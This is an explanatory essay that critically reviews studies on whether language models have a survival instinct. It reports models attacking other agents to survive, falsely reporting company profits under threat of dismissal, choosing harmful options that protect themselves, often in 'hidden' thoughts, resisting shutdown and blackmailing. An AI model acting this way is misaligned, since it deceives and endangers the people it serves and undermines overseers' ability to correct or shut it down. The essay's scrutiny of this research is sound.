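In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight language models control agents in a simulated world, a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used two units of energy and staying put used one. Food gave an agent 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, kill others to take theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce. At each step, the program gave the model a description of what was nearby and prompted it for its "thoughts and feelings" and its next action, without ever instructing it to survive.

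In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Killing the other agent could postpone death by about 20 steps at most. Masumori and Ikegami repeated this test after adding one sentence to the instructions, "You are a player in a simulation game." In a different test they told agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, either by a safe route or across poison that would kill them "soon". The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or followed the instruction to go north:

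| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

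Masumori and Ikegami regard the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts, which they think the models absorbed from human writing. The agents in the two-agent test had no task, so they can't have attacked to finish one. It is therefore more likely that they imitated human writing than that they worked out that they had to survive to reach a goal, although a model might also have inferred from the rules about energy and death that staying alive was the goal.

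The models behaved inconsistently across the tests, which makes it harder to believe that they have a survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but when energy was short it gave some of its own away in 83 per cent of trials. Self-protection also did not increase with ability. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the stronger models, never attacked and always obeyed.

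Only GPT-4o clearly protected itself in both tests, and its attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent with the sentence about a game. These percentages are consistent with five attacks in six trials without the sentence and one in six with it. With six trials of each kind, a gap at least this large would appear about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence made no difference.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the game because its earlier attacks were not mere game-playing. People, too, stop running when they learn a fire alarm is only a drill. But a model that continues stories would also change its behaviour when a story about death became a story about a game. Masumori and Ikegami did test alternatives to the phrase "attack and kill" in preliminary trials, and "attack" and "attack and eliminate" gave similar results.

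The poison test has a different problem, because an agent that turned back may have given up a task it could not have completed. Models that always obeyed got about seven squares north on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, presumably because the poison killed them on the way. A better test would use poison that killed the agent only after it had delivered the treasure.

### Choices under survival pressure

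Lu and colleagues put language models in situations closer to office work. The four models that calculated a company's results were told that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. In the third year of losses, Qwen3-235B reported a false profit in two of its five runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each did so in four. The comparison with the profitable years shows that the models could do the job, but not whether the false reports resulted from the threat of dismissal or from the pressure that bad results alone might create.

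Lu and colleagues then built a larger test of 1,000 situations, combining 20 fields of work, ten roles for the AI and five kinds of crisis. In one situation, a more efficient rival threatens an AI that allocates medical resources, and the AI can secretly alter the rival's test results. Each situation offers a safe choice, which may lead to the AI's shutdown, and a risky one, which protects the AI but may harm people. Another language model wrote the situations, and paid workers checked them. The researchers tested 20 models three times each, presenting the two choices in random order.

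Each model was asked to write two sets of thoughts, one to show to users and one to keep hidden, and to make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 0.9 per cent of its public thoughts and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones. For Grok-4, the figures were 2.7 and 68.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 made the risky choice in only 2.9 per cent of its hidden thoughts, but it refused to choose in about a third of cases.

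Lu and colleagues conclude that many models hide a readiness to do harm in order to survive. However, telling a model to write secret thoughts as well as public ones is close to telling it to play a character with something to hide. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, showed the opposite pattern, making the risky choice in 25.3 per cent of its public thoughts and 1.3 per cent of its hidden ones. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to find out what a model really thinks.

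They also asked three small models for a single answer, and then added a paragraph about how important it was to complete the task. These are the percentages of risky choices:

| Model | Public thoughts | Hidden thoughts | Single answer | Single answer, task stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 25.8 | 8.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3 | 45.9 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.1 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 14.1 |

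All three models made far fewer risky choices when they had to give only one answer. The paragraph added for the last column included a warning that after shutdown the model would be "nothing more than an inactive, useless entity", so the increase there may come from the threat as much as from the task. This makes it weaker evidence that models derive self-preservation from a task. Paragraphs about the model's value to society and about long-term benefits also raised the rates, but by less.

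Models still produced risky behaviour at similar rates when Lu and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, or kept them but took out the specific actions, so the format does not seem to explain the results.

### Role-play, unclear instructions and side effects

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that in other tests, models sometimes resisted being switched off. Researchers disagree about what this behaviour means.

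In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry argues that models that appear to resist shutdown are role-playing. A model placed in a story of office intrigue will continue the intrigue because its training prepared it to do so. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that the same model would write romance if placed in a romance novel. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that language misleads us, and that nobody worries that a video-making program will resist being shut down before it finishes a video, because it doesn't talk.

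The effects of the word "game" and of the request for hidden thoughts are consistent with role-play. As Boudry and Mitchell both point out, a model playing a part could still do real damage if it had access to a bank account. Role-play also leaves open whether a model has a survival drive. If a model played a character that protected itself in every situation, whatever anyone asked of it, the role would work much like a drive.

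Instructions can also be unclear. A model may be told to finish a job and to accept shutdown, but not which takes priority. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that clearer instructions made resistance rarer in most models but did not end it, so unclear instructions can explain only some of the cases. Other instructions clearly put the goal first. Quanta Magazine describes a test in which researchers told a model to pursue its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered.

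*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* favours a third explanation, that self-preservation is a side effect of pursuing goals. The model need not work out that it must survive. Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, which may teach the models to get around obstacles, and a model with this habit might treat a shutdown as another obstacle. Mitchell doubts that goals lead to self-preservation so easily, since people who go to fetch coffee do not first make sure that nobody can stop them.

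### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model. As it processes text, a language model produces long lists of numbers, and a pattern in these numbers can stand for a concept. Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each one.
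2. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about one emotion, such as fear.
3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. What remained was the pattern for fear.

These patterns became active in new texts where people would expect the emotion. They also responded to meaning. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the size of the dose changed the activity.

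To find out whether the patterns affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and rated each activity as chess players are rated. They then strengthened one pattern while the model read about some of the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that the model chose half the time would now be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" strengthened and 15 per cent with "hostile" strengthened. They also report that such patterns affect how often the model misbehaves, including by blackmail.

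Lu and colleagues similarly tested a pattern for self-preservation in their three small models. It was more active when a model made a risky choice. Strengthening it made such choices more common, and weakening it made them rarer.

Emotion-like patterns can therefore influence harmful behaviour, but they may not be the model's own emotions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that much simpler lists of numbers, which record only how words tend to occur together, can also identify many of the emotions in stories that never name them. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest contains many words that often appear near "desperate". A model's ability to recognise emotions is thus weaker evidence that it has them, but this finding does not explain why changing a pattern changes the model's choices.

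*Functional Emotion Without Character* also offers an explanation for that. A model uses its concept of fear to predict what a frightened character will do, so strengthening the concept changes the text whether or not anything in the model is afraid. Evidence of the model's own affect would have to depend on what had happened to the model itself, and human writing about emotion would have to be insufficient to explain it.

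Adolphs also recognises an emotion partly by its persistence, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that represented the assistant's emotional state. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, though the model can recover what the assistant was "feeling" from earlier passages. The researchers call these states functional emotions and say that they do not imply any conscious experience.

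### What would count as a survival drive

A language model with a survival drive should protect itself in many contexts, such as a story about a hospital, a simulated world and ordinary work, without anyone suggesting it. Lu and colleagues tested this across 20 fields of work, but every situation contained a threat. In the simulated-world study, models had two ways to protect themselves, and most did not use both. Neither study followed a model from one conversation to the next, and the agents in the simulated world could remember only their last three steps.

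The model should also be willing to give up something it otherwise prefers in order to survive. The agents that abandoned the treasure come closest to showing this, if they could have reached it. In Lu and colleagues' situations, other people usually bear the loss. Researchers could measure a model's preferences among tasks, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, then test which tasks it would give up to avoid being shut down. If it gave up only tasks it cared little about, the drive would be weak. Nobody in these studies has run such a test.

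Finally, the behaviour should not depend on the wording or on a particular task. Researchers have tested the effect of wording most, and it matters a great deal. One sentence about a game may have stopped most of GPT-4o's attacks, and asking for a single answer made risky choices much rarer. Researchers have done less to test whether the behaviour depends on a task. The attacks in the simulated world occurred without a task, but only in three of the eight models. Researchers could also give a model a task and tell it that an equally good replacement was ready to take over. A motive derived from the task should then disappear, as with the coffee robot, but a drive like fear should remain.
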